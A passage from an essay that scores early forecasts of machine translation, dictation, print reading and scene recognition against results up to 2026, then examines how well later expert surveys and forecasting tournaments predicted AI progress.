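In 1984 Gaines judged that the translation and speech targets were not very demanding. Whether that was true of translation depends on whether the target of 90% accuracy refers to words or sentences. If it refers to words, and errors fall independently, only about 12% of twenty-word sentences would be entirely correct (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and people would have to check nearly everything. If it refers to sentences, the target was far beyond any system of the time. The picture target mostly concerned storage and retrieval, and Gaines thought the programme was unlikely to attempt general computer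 vision.

The programme cost about ¥54 billion ($417 million), according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). It produced prototype computers that performed many logical inferences at once. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the programme had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japanese industry wanted, in a story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Tick wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers admired the programme's vision and considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware its main failure.

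In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven (1992) defended the programme against critics who thought its estimates for speech were too ambitious and its reliance on logic was a mistake. He argued that the planners had no alternative when they chose logic, because neural networks were still about seven years away. This is wrong for speech at least, since IBM's group had been using statistics for ten years when the programme began.

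The Japanese planners were roughly right about when a large-vocabulary speech typewriter would appear, but wrong about what it would need. In 1990 Dragon Systems, an American company founded by James and Janet Baker, began selling DragonDictate, which recognised 30,000 words if the user paused after each one. The Japanese target was 10,000 words and apparently did not specify continuous speech. Dragon Systems used hidden Markov models, and its program did not analyse the meaning of the text.

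Another Japanese project aimed to interpret telephone calls automatically. The Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications launched it in 1984 on a 15-year schedule, and the ATR research institute in Kyoto carried it out. In January 1993 ATR demonstrated a prototype with partners in Munich and Pittsburgh. By then, according to Language International's *ATR demonstration* (1993), a practical system was thought unlikely before about 2008.

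According to Waibel (1997), in *Multilingual Speech Processing*, the systems the partners had demonstrated accepted continuous speech in English, German or Japanese. They translated well, but only when speakers used grammatical sentences about registering for a conference and kept to a 500-word vocabulary. People rarely speak grammatically for long, so this was still an easy form of the task.

Other forecasters expected speech translation sooner than ATR did. Silberman (2000), in *Talking to Strangers*, found a 1998 magazine forecast of a prototype translating telephone from AT&T and ATR by the end of 1999. He also quoted President Clinton's promise in January 2000 that researchers would soon bring "devices that can translate foreign languages as fast as you can speak".

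In November 2012 the Japanese telephone company NTT Docomo began to offer automatic interpreting of ordinary calls. If that counts as a practical system, the original schedule, which implied 1999, was 13 years too early, and the revised date of 2008 was four years too early. The revision benefited from nine years of work and a prototype.

Waibel thought that unrestricted simultaneous translation would remain impossible "for the foreseeable future". Eight years later his own groups in Pittsburgh and Karlsruhe demonstrated a system that translated lectures on any subject as the speaker talked. The system made many mistakes, and Waibel had not said how good the translation had to be, so it is unclear whether the system proved him wrong.

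### When each task arrived

The table gives dates for the main tasks that learning from examples had reached by 2016. The dates mark very different stages of progress, so they alone do not show which task was hardest.

| Task and date | Stage | Data or computing | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten postcode digits, 1989 | Laboratory test on real mail | 7,291 training digits | 5% of 2,007 new digits wrong |
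| Amounts on cheques, 1996 | Product in banks | About 500,000 images of characters | On printed business cheques, 82% read correctly, 17% rejected, 1% wrong |
| Continuous dictation, 1997 | Product for home computers | A 133 MHz processor and 32 megabytes of memory | New users copied text at 13.6 correct words a minute by voice and 32.5 by keyboard |
| Free web translation, 1997 with written rules, 2006 with statistics | Product | A language model from 2 trillion words, described in 2007 | 4.89 out of 6 for English to Spanish in 2016, against 5.50 for people |
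| Naming objects in photographs, 2012 | Research contest | 1.2 million labelled pictures, and two graphics processors for about six days | Correct name missing from five guesses for 15.3% of pictures, against 26.2% for the next-best team |
| Neural translation, 2016 | Product | 96 graphics processors for six days, for a research version from English to French | 5.43 out of 6 on the same English to Spanish test |

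**Postcodes and cheques.** Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories read the postcode digits with a neural network, a program that passes an image through several layers of weighted sums. When the network gives a wrong answer during training, back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. Their network applied the same small feature detectors to every part of the image, so if a printed I moves one column to the right, the detectors respond in the same way one column further over. The template matching of the 1950s would have failed after such a shift. Uhr and Vossler's program had also generated its own features, but it did not have thousands of digits from real envelopes to learn from.

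To read an amount on a cheque, a program also has to find where one digit ends and the next begins. The Bell system tried many ways of dividing the amount, scored each with the network, and chose the best path through the possibilities, much as Harpy had done with words. Its builders considered it worth selling if it read half the cheques and made errors on only 1%, since people could handle the rest. The National Bureau of Standards had worked out the same trade-off in 1961 for machines that rejected doubtful characters.

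**Dictation.** Dragon NaturallySpeaking removed the need to pause between words. The typing comparison in the table comes from Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues at IBM, who tested three commercial programs soon after Dragon's release. People speak much faster than they type, as the defenders of speech recognition had told Pierce, but new users lost that advantage because they spent so much time finding and correcting errors. Users later became more practised and the software improved, so this result describes the product's first years, when it was most useful to people who could not type easily.

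**Free web translation.** AltaVista's Babel Fish, the first popular service, relied little on statistics. It used software with hand-written rules from Systran, a company that a former Georgetown researcher had founded in 1968. When Silberman put an English paragraph through Spanish and German and back, "Three Blind Mice" became "three hidden mice". The web and cheap computing determined when the public got free translation, which was about a decade before Google replaced Systran's software with a statistical system.

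**Objects in photographs.** In the ImageNet contest, programs had to choose among 1,000 categories, including "umbrella". Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won in 2012 with a much larger network of the kind that LeCun had used. It learned to recognize umbrellas from labeled photographs, without a programmer's description of one. Minsky and Papert had blamed earlier failures on programs that processed an image in only one direction. This network also worked in one direction, but training adjusted all its layers together, so the early layers learned to detect features that the later ones could use.

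By 2015 the best program missed 3.6% of the test pictures. A researcher who had practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 of the pictures missed 5.1%, and many of his errors were between similar categories, such as breeds of dog. Understanding a scene takes much more than naming one object in it. In a 2015 contest for programs that wrote captions, judges rated the best program's caption at least as good as a person's about 27% of the time, compared with 64% for captions by other people.

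**Neural translation.** Google's 2016 system replaced the two factors of the noisy-channel rule with a single network, which read the whole French sentence and estimated P(*e* | *f*) directly, one English word at a time. It could therefore use *mangé* ("ate") to choose between "lawyer" and "avocado" for *avocat*, however many words separated the two French words. Google's own raters scored translations of sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. From English to Spanish, the neural system closed 87% of the gap in score between the statistical system and human translators. From Chinese to English it closed 60%, scoring 4.26 against 4.64 for human translators.

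### The parity claims of 2016 to 2018

Neural networks also improved speech recognition. One standard test, Switchboard, uses recorded telephone calls between strangers. In 2011, replacing part of the hidden Markov model with a neural network reduced the word error rate on this test from 23.6% to 16.1%, with the same 309 hours of training speech. In 2016, Microsoft claimed that its system matched human accuracy on the test.

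Microsoft had given the same recordings to professional transcribers. One person typed what was said, and a second listened again and corrected the text. The table shows their error rates beside those IBM obtained in 2017 from the best of the transcribers it hired. The second test, CallHome, consists of calls between friends and relatives, which are harder to follow.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
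|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

By IBM's standard, neither company had matched people, and on calls between friends the machines were well behind. Microsoft's system equalled the 5.1% on Switchboard later in 2017. But the training recordings included other calls by most of the speakers in that test, which may have helped the machines. Such accuracy also didn't extend to all speakers. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested commercial systems from five companies, including Microsoft and IBM, on interviews recorded in the United States. The average error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers.

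In March 2018 Microsoft made a similar claim for translating news from Chinese to English. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores that bilingual raters gave to human and machine translations. The raters judged one sentence at a time. Microsoft published the translations, and within months two other groups of researchers had used them to check the claim.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators whether a machine or a human translation conveyed the original better. For single sentences, they preferred the machine translation in 50% of cases and the human one in 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. For whole articles, they preferred the human translation in 52% of cases and the machine one in 37%. Some errors can be noticed only by reading more than one sentence. In one article, for example, the machine translation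 used several different names for the same service.

Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and when the researchers used only sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than Microsoft's. Microsoft had shown parity with Bar-Hillel's standard, the work of an average qualified translator, on a set of separate sentences, about half of them translations, but not on Chinese news articles.

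## How systems of 2025 and 2026 do on the old targets

Microsoft's raters in 2018 saw one sentence at a time, and about half the Chinese sentences were translations. The field's main contest, at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), no longer has either flaw. Systems translate whole documents originally written in the source language, and human raters score the output. The results are good evidence of whether machines meet Bar-Hillel's 1960 target of unedited translation as good as an average qualified translator's.

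### Translation against human translators

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, did best overall and beat the other models in 14 language pairs. The human translation reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs, so in the other nine at least one machine scored clearly higher.

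People did better in the 2026 contest. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the human ratings for 16 language pairs, in which raters marked errors and scored each passage from 0 to 100. Human translation from scratch ranked first of 44 entries. A second kind of human entry, machine drafts corrected by a person, ranked eighth when scores were averaged over passages and second when they were averaged over documents. A spoken clip counts as one passage and a software document as up to 37, so averaging over documents gives speech much more weight.

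Speech is also where people are still ahead. Translators who worked from scratch scored about 83 on spoken clips and 84 on everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 79 and 84, going by the gaps that Kanojia and colleagues give. The comparison is rough because the human translations cover only six of the 16 pairs, but it suggests that the best machines had about caught up with the contest's translators on written text, and that most of the human lead came from speech. WMT (2026) had also planned a harder task than Bar-Hillel's, with instructions about tone, terminology and file format.

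In 2025, too, speech was the hardest material, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts containing mistakes. Literary texts were the easiest, although Weaver had expected little from machines in literature. This is weak evidence against him because the English sample was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. The organisers had also chosen the most difficult news, speech and social media texts, but did not have enough literary material to do the same.

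A machine first met Bar-Hillel's standard for written text in the best-served language pairs in about 2024 or 2025, though the exact date is hard to determine. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) considered the best English-to-Spanish output close to flawless, but they still described machine translation as "Not Solved Yet" in their subtitle.

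### When a machine does the judging

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often score translations with another program. In 2025 such programs ranked the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human raters then placed it considerably lower.

Automatic and human ratings disagreed just as clearly in 2026. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language model that judges translations without comparing them to a human version. Across seven language pairs, it gave human translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3 and machine drafts corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry. The paper suggests that the model might reward polish or might penalise the freer wording of translation from scratch. Human raters ranked translation from scratch first, which favours the second explanation.

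Companies' own results therefore call for some caution. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) and Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) both rely on a language model to judge translations. The Cohere paper also says the top systems have mostly "solved" an older test of translation from English into 55 languages and dialects. That may be true, but a program that ranks good human translations in the middle of the table cannot establish it.

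Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used automatic quality measures to pick the best version of each. In 154 cases the chosen version seemed to be in the wrong language, although a few of these were false alarms. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 were not, and 51 of those were in Russian. The measures had given fluent Russian higher scores than correct Kazakh. This is an extreme form of Bar-Hillel's worry that smooth output could mislead readers, although here the errors got past software rather than a person.

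### Large and small languages

Among the national languages in the 2026 contest, the leading systems did not score much worse on those with few speakers. The table gives the approximate average score of six leading systems for translation from English, calculated from the figures that Kanojia and colleagues report.

| Into | Documents | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 198 | 88.5 |
| Icelandic | 192 | 82.5 |
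| Armenian | 198 | 82.2 |
| Russian | 189 | 81.6 |
| Kazakh | 181 | 81.5 |
| Belarusian | 136 | 76.5 |
| German | 68 | 69.0 |

The table suggests that the leading systems now write respectable Icelandic, a language with fewer than half a million speakers. It doesn't show that machines translate into Armenian better than into German, because different people rated each language, the mix of documents varied, and the German sample was small.

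The gap shows up in weaker systems and in languages with little written material. Most of the Russian and Ukrainian text produced in place of Kazakh and Belarusian came from smaller models. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), a copy of the conference programme, lists papers on Ladin and Ligurian, two minority languages of northern Italy, including one with "Learning the Limits" in its title. Thousands of languages have even less text for a program to learn from, so the leading systems' results in Icelandic are weak evidence of how well they translate those languages.

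### What became of the pen

In an informal trial from English into Italian, the translation services Google Translate and DeepL passed Bar-Hillel's test. They translated the "pen" that held Little John's toy box as *recinto*, an enclosure. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model from 2023, translated it as *penna*, a writing pen.

The two successes are less informative than they look. Bar-Hillel claimed that no program could enable a computer to *determine* which meaning was right, but a program can give the right answer without determining the meaning. For example, it might have learned that "in the pen" usually refers to an enclosure, and so would mistranslate a sentence about an ink cartridge in a pen. Bar-Hillel's sentence has also been famous for more than sixty years, so a system may have learned from texts that explain the answer. Even the right answer is uncertain, because *recinto* can also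 describe a sheep pen, and nothing in the story rules out that Little John lives on a farm.

A better test uses many unfamiliar sentences. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 written for the purpose, each with one translation that makes sense and one that does not. Some contain a word with two meanings, and others have two possible grammatical structures. The results cover only translation networks from before today's large models, so they do not show what current systems can do. *DIBIMT* (2025), a test of ambiguous words, includes an error by the model behind an early version of ChatGPT. Asked to translate a sentence about barking the roof of a hut, which means covering it with bark, the model wrote in Italian about peeling the bark off.

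WMT's human ratings don't show how often systems choose the wrong meaning of a word. Raters marked more than 560,000 errors in 2026 and graded each as minor or major, but they did not record what kind of error it was. The scores do suggest that word-meaning errors are not common enough to put the best systems far behind human translators on written text, and Bar-Hillel's standard allowed for a translator's usual number of mistakes.

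Bar-Hillel argued that choosing the right meaning of a word takes knowledge of the world, and that a machine could not have that knowledge. Modern systems are evidence against the second claim. They learned many facts about boxes, pens and children from ordinary text, without anyone compiling the universal encyclopedia that he called chimerical.

The first claim has held up fairly well. Translation improved as systems learned from more text, which contains facts about the world as well as grammar. GPT-4's mistake also fits Bar-Hillel's doubt that anyone could get a machine to use such facts when a person would. The model could probably have answered correctly if asked whether a toy box fits inside a writing pen, but it did not apply that fact while translating.

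### Reading print and handwriting

Computers now read clean modern print so easily that much current research concerns old or damaged pages. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) describes tests in which OCR programs transcribed scanned newspapers in old-style fonts and a general language model corrected the transcripts. The best combination got 1.53% of characters and 4.93% of words wrong. In 2009, Tanner and colleagues measured error rates of 16.4% for characters and 22% for words in the British Library's newspaper archive. The newspapers were different, so the comparison is only a rough measure of progress.

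An accuracy of 98.5% on worn newspapers is within the range that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered sufficient for most uses of OCR. Clean pages in modern typefaces are easier, so current systems meet the target of reading ordinary print reliably. The newspaper result would still not have satisfied the customers of 1961, who wanted no more than one error in 100,000 characters, because it has about one in 65.

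The correction step uses context as the National Bureau of Standards had hoped in 1961, but on a far larger scale. It works only if the language model corrects errors in the transcript without changing anything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max gave the largest and most consistent improvements. A smaller model, Qwen3 32B, raised the character error rate of Apple's OCR from 3.66% to 4.80% because it tended to add text of its own.

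Newer systems often use a single vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, both to read the page and to fill in faint words using what it has learned about the language. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) examines the risk of such guesses in a collection of historical Uruguayan documents, some of them about human rights investigations. If a model cannot read a name and supplies a plausible one, it may get only five or six characters wrong. On a page of 2,500 characters, that adds about 0.2 percentage points to the character error rate, but the error could lead a historian to accuse the wrong officer. Bledsoe and Browning's 1959 program made the same kind of mistake when it turned "usual" into "great".

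*Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (2026) proposes scoring names and similar items separately. It cites work in which vision-language models transcribed historical collections very accurately but made different errors from older OCR programs. Obsolete typefaces, damaged print and complicated layouts still cause trouble.

Layout was already a problem in 1961, when the Bureau suggested having people cover the diagrams and footnotes before the machine read the page. A program can now do the equivalent. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) cites a study of nineteenth-century pages with several columns, in which systems that worked out the layout first did substantially better than those that read the page directly. But it calls performance on complex, degraded pages an open question. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair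 Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026), which covers a contest in correcting old transcripts, reports that results depend heavily on the language, period and type of document, and that methods that work across different collections are still hard to find.

Forecasts about handwriting are harder to score because the early forecasters barely defined the task. Minot's "much more complicated tasks" could mean reading a postcode or a doctor's notes. General models can now read more than the digits on envelopes and cheques, and can use context to transcribe many letters written in joined handwriting from a photograph. Their success still varies greatly with the writer and the condition of the page, and the risk of invented words is highest in writing that is hard to check.

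### Dictation outside the studio

The easiest widely used speech test today is the clean part of LibriSpeech, which consists of recordings of people reading books aloud. The best recognisers have got about 98% of its words right for several years, without being adjusted to the speaker. They far exceed the phonetic typewriter of the 1950s, which had to be adjusted to each user's voice.

The speech typewriter was supposed to take dictation from anyone, but accents still affect how well recognisers work. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) compares several open recognisers on LibriSpeech and on recordings of 57 Nepali speakers of English. Every recogniser did substantially worse on the Nepali speakers. Background noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because only three speakers reported noisy surroundings and none reported very noisy ones.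 More than half of the speakers worked in engineering or technology, so they were probably more used to English than most people in Nepal.

In many languages, speech recognition is still poor for everyone. In *Nufo*, Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026) assembled 174 hours of recordings in Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, and trained existing speech models on them. The best model got 38% of words wrong. In 2011, researchers had reached an error rate of 16% on English telephone calls with 309 hours of training speech, so a shortage of recordings probably isn't the whole explanation. The English systems could also draw on vast amounts of written English.

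Ewe is one of many languages that the usual tests leave out. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) combined six collections to compare 52 speech recognisers in 39 African languages. The usual tests also contain little accented, emotional, noisy or conversational speech, and *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) adds a separate set of recordings for each kind. At least three people corrected a machine's draft of each transcript. Starting from a draft is a sensible way to save time, but people who do so may overlook some of the machine's mistakes.

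Ordinary recorded English falls between these extremes. The two commercial recognisers that Gu and colleagues compared in 2026 had error rates of about 10% and 11%. For the 2025 translation contest, Kocmi and colleagues transcribed clips from online videos with Whisper, a popular recogniser from OpenAI. Whisper sometimes produced words nobody had said, and it almost never punctuated Japanese. Translators from Czech had to correct its transcripts against the video before translating. In 2026 Cohere's researchers gave their automatic judge a transcript that people had cleaned up, to reduce the effect of recognition errors.

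Pierce argued that a machine would need a native speaker's knowledge of a language to recognize speech. That requirement was too strict for careful speech in a major language, since programs took useful dictation long before anyone credited them with such knowledge. He may have been closer to right about conversation on a noisy train.

### Naming things and knowing where they are

The goal in MIT's 1966 memo was a program that could name balls, bricks, cigarette packs, tools and cups. Machines passed that goal in the 2010s, when they learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Even small models can now also count objects in pictures. *Metric-Bench* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right number of objects in about 92% of test pictures.

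The same model did much worse on questions that matter to a robot, answering only 42% correctly on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical surroundings. A version that the researchers had trained to judge distances reached 44%. On another test, RoboSpatial, that version got 84% of questions about relative position right, such as whether one object is to the left of another, but only 56% of questions about whether an object would fit in a particular place. These are yes-or-no questions, so guessing would give about 50%. General knowledge of the sizes of toy boxes and playpens is enough to tell which fits inside the other, but a robot has to judge whether the box in front of it fits in a specific gap.

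Larger models are better at this but far from reliable. *IDEAL-Bench* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single image of a furnished room and asked for the position, orientation and size of every visible object. The rooms were realistic computer models, so the researchers knew the exact answers. The best system scored 62.1 out of 100. That score includes marks for recognising objects and for a physically plausible arrangement, so it does not measure geometry alone.

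*Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) separates the two abilities more clearly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an overall score of 59.5, ahead of Qwen3.8-Max with 48.4. In every combination of model and setting, the models were better at working out how objects were positioned relative to one another than at recovering actual distances and sizes. The difference was largest for objects on a table. Minsky and Papert chose a littered desk top as one of their first useful targets in 1970, and a mechanical arm needs the distance to a cup on that desk, as well as its name, to reach for it.

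GPT-6 Astra planned a route successfully in only 30.3% of attempts, even though the scoring allowed for errors in overall scale. That rate does not apply to robots in general, because a robot can measure distances with a laser or a depth camera, as Garvey's office program did in the 1970s, and engineers can give it a map.

Current models can identify a teapot and tell you that it is behind a cup, but they often misjudge how far behind it is. Roberts's 1963 program could calculate where a block stood, though it could not have identified a teapot.

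### Targets met and unmet

The table uses the early forecasters' own targets. A date in the last column is the first year a system met the target, or the part of it described.

| Task | Original target | Met? | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reliable and versatile reader for ordinary print (1959) | In full for modern print; in part for old or damaged pages | 1976 for reading aloud; no clear date for clean text |
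| Reading | At most one error in 100,000 characters (customers, 1961) | Not on old newspapers, where the best recent result is one in 65 | – |
| Reading | "Much more complicated tasks" of recognition (Minot, 1959) | Too vague to score | – |
| Translation | Some stated percentage of errors (Weaver, 1949) | Too vague to score, because he stated no percentage | – |
| Translation | Useful text without human translation or editing (Pierce, 1965) | In full for widely written languages | 1997 for the gist |
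| Translation | Correct grammar (RAND panel, 1964) | In full for major languages, though the meaning may still be wrong | About 2016 |
| Translation | FAHQT, as good as an average qualified translator (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | In part: written text in some language pairs | 2024 or 2025 |
| Dictation | Phonetic typewriter for one user (1956) | In full | 1990, with pauses between words |
| Dictation | Speech typewriter for anyone's ordinary speech | In part: major languages and familiar accents | 1997 for users who trained the program |
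| Dictation | Knowledge comparable to a native speaker's (Pierce, 1969) | Too vague to score | – |
| Scenes | Name balls, bricks, tools and cups (Papert, 1966) | In full | Between 2012 and 2015 |
| Scenes | Analyse a littered desk top (Minsky and Papert, 1970) | In part: names and rough arrangement, but not reliable distances | 2010s for names |
| Scenes | Steer a mobile robot over unfamiliar ground (Minsky and Papert, 1970) | In part | 2020 for driverless taxis, in areas their operator had mapped |

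## Whether later experts timed these tasks better

The early forecasters made their predictions when no machine did any of the four tasks well. Researchers who forecast the same tasks from 2016 on already had web translation, dictation software and programs that named objects in photographs. They had to predict how fast existing systems would improve, which is usually easier than predicting when someone will invent the first ones.

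### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times with nearly the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which ran in May and June 2016. It went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied. The survey covered 32 milestones, but each person saw only some of them, so only 42 people gave dates for translation and 33 for transcription.

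Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a second round, held between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median dates from the two rounds and judged which milestones machines had met by 2023. The table lists the eight that involve translation, speech or vision.

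| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Year met, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2023 | 2027 | Not met |
| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert listener can't tell the recording from a voice actor's | 2026 | 2027 | Not met |
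| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it | 2024 | 2027 | Not met |
| Use a short video of a scene to show it from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | Not met |
| Translate a newly discovered language with the help of one bilingual document | 2036 | 2032 | Not met |

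None of the milestones is about OCR, probably because researchers no longer considered reading print an open problem.

Alexander judged that the 2016 respondents were right about sorting pictures and expected two other milestones four or five years later than they happened. Machines have probably met the translation milestone since then. By 2025 the best systems in a translation contest beat the human translators in most language pairs, and an untrained bilingual person should be easier to match. If so, the date forecast in 2016 for translation was at most about two years too early, and the date forecast in 2022 was at least two years too late.

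The 2022 respondents did worse. Alexander dates two of the vision milestones to 2021, yet respondents a year later expected them in 2025 and 2027. He suspects that many people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. The table fits this suspicion, since four of the eight medians from the 2016 survey are exactly ten years after it, and five of the eight from the 2022 survey are exactly five years after it. But some respondents may have known little about work outside their own specialty, or disagreed that the milestones had been met.

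*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, held in October 2023, which drew 2,778 replies and about 250 estimates for each task. Respondents expected machines to do all eight tasks in the table within ten years. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 since the previous round, and the typical forecast for transcription fell by about 2.7 years, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 4.4. The forecast for translation fell by the same amount, but this may be chance, since the margin of error ran from a fall of 7.6 years to a rise of 2.3.

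Respondents to a separate survey in late 2019, reported in Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also predicted earlier dates for several milestones than respondents had in 2016. The comparison is loose because, as AI Impacts points out, Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions.

### How the question changed the answer

AI Impacts asked for each date in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. If people have settled opinions, the two methods should produce matching answers.

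Later experts often timed these tasks no better. In a 2016 survey, some respondents were asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to sort unfamiliar pictures, and they answered about 2020. Others were asked how likely this was by 2026, and they also answered 50%, so the forecast was four years or ten depending on how the question was asked.

Across the surveys, asking for chances usually produced later forecasts. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked ten of the 2016 tasks and found that this pattern was less regular. Asking for chances gave later forecasts for transcription and for learning from subtitled films. It made no difference for reading aloud or for the video of a scene, and it gave an earlier forecast for the newly discovered language.

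The forecasts also depend on how the answers are combined. Alexander's dates come only from people who named years, and they put translation seven years away and transcription ten. Grace and colleagues used both groups, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave 8 years for translation and 7.8 for transcription. The same survey can therefore support the claim that experts thought translation was clearly easier or the claim that they thought the two were about equally hard.

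Wording had the largest effect on the most general question. Experts surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when asked about every *occupation*, they put the date at 2138. The gap remained in the fourth round, held in December 2024, with results published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

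### Two judges, opposite verdicts

In February 2023 Levermore judged that machines had met the transcription milestone but not the translation one. In the online discussion of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader who was evidently Alexander wrote that he had planned to judge both the opposite way.

Alexander and Levermore disagreed about the standard for transcription. Alexander thought a machine had to match the best human transcribers, and he cited an article expressing doubt that one could. Levermore pointed out that the milestone only requires matching "a typical human". He cited OpenAI's report on Whisper, in which the system came very close to matching professional transcribers, and reasoned that a typical person does worse than a professional. He read the standard correctly, but the milestone also requires handling varied accents and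 background noise. Another reader tried Whisper on a noisy recording, thought a typical person would have done better, and would have counted the milestone as unmet.

Alexander and Levermore agreed on the standard for translation but had little evidence about whether machines had met it. Alexander had run a few quick tests on ChatGPT. Levermore had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than a machine. He also knew of an organisation that still paid bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese. Neither had compared people and machines on most types of text in most popular languages, which is what the milestone describes.

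By the time Alexander published his article, he had come to agree with Levermore on both. But one table in the article dates transcription to 2022, and another lists it as unmet.

Whether the experts look accurate can depend on which verdict is used. A Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore calculated a score of 0.21 for the 2016 experts over all 32 milestones. His method gives the following scores for the eight milestones in the table.

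| Verdict on translation and transcription | Brier score for the eight milestones |
|---|---|
| Neither met | 0.14 |
| Only one met (either one) | 0.24 |
| Both met | 0.34 |

The experts therefore did much better than a coin toss, about as well, or much worse, depending on two verdicts that informed people dispute. Levermore's method exaggerates the differences between these results because it rounds each forecast down to 10% or 50%. A better method would reduce them but could not settle the two verdicts.

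The word "feasible" also makes the forecasts hard to score, because a laboratory might have been able to meet a milestone within a year but never tried, and nobody outside can check. Levermore counted only what laboratories had disclosed, so his count of successes is conservative.

### Tournaments with known results

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these disputes by asking people to predict a number that somebody will later publish. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, with prize money for accuracy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

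To test for bias, he checked where each true value fell within the range the crowd had thought possible. If forecasts are unbiased, about half the true values should be above the crowd's median and half below. The forecasts for all 69 questions together passed this test, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Scores on text and image benchmarks were among the biggest surprises.

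The crowd's accuracy was modest. On Metaculus's scale, a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 in this tournament and 2.17 across all the site's numerical questions.

Forecasters in a smaller 2021 contest made larger errors in the same direction. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, forecasters on the site Hypermind expected the best system to answer 57% of a broad set of exam questions correctly by June 2022, and it answered 68%. They expected 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the actual figure was 50%. A year after the contest, Jacob Steinhardt, who ran it, had just seen how quickly scores could rise. He made his own forecasts for July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his range.

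The research organisation Epoch AI found smaller errors when it reviewed forecasts for 2025. The 421 forecasters, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, predicted scores on five benchmarks about a year ahead. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for research-level mathematics and for machine-learning problems, seven percentage points too high for repairing software and 20 points too low for cybersecurity.

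None of the five covered translation, speech or reading print. The closest was OSWorld, which tests whether a program can do ordinary computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. This usually requires the program to interpret what is on the screen. Forecasters expected the best score to rise from 24.5% to 60%, but it reached 72.6%.

### Early and recent errors compared

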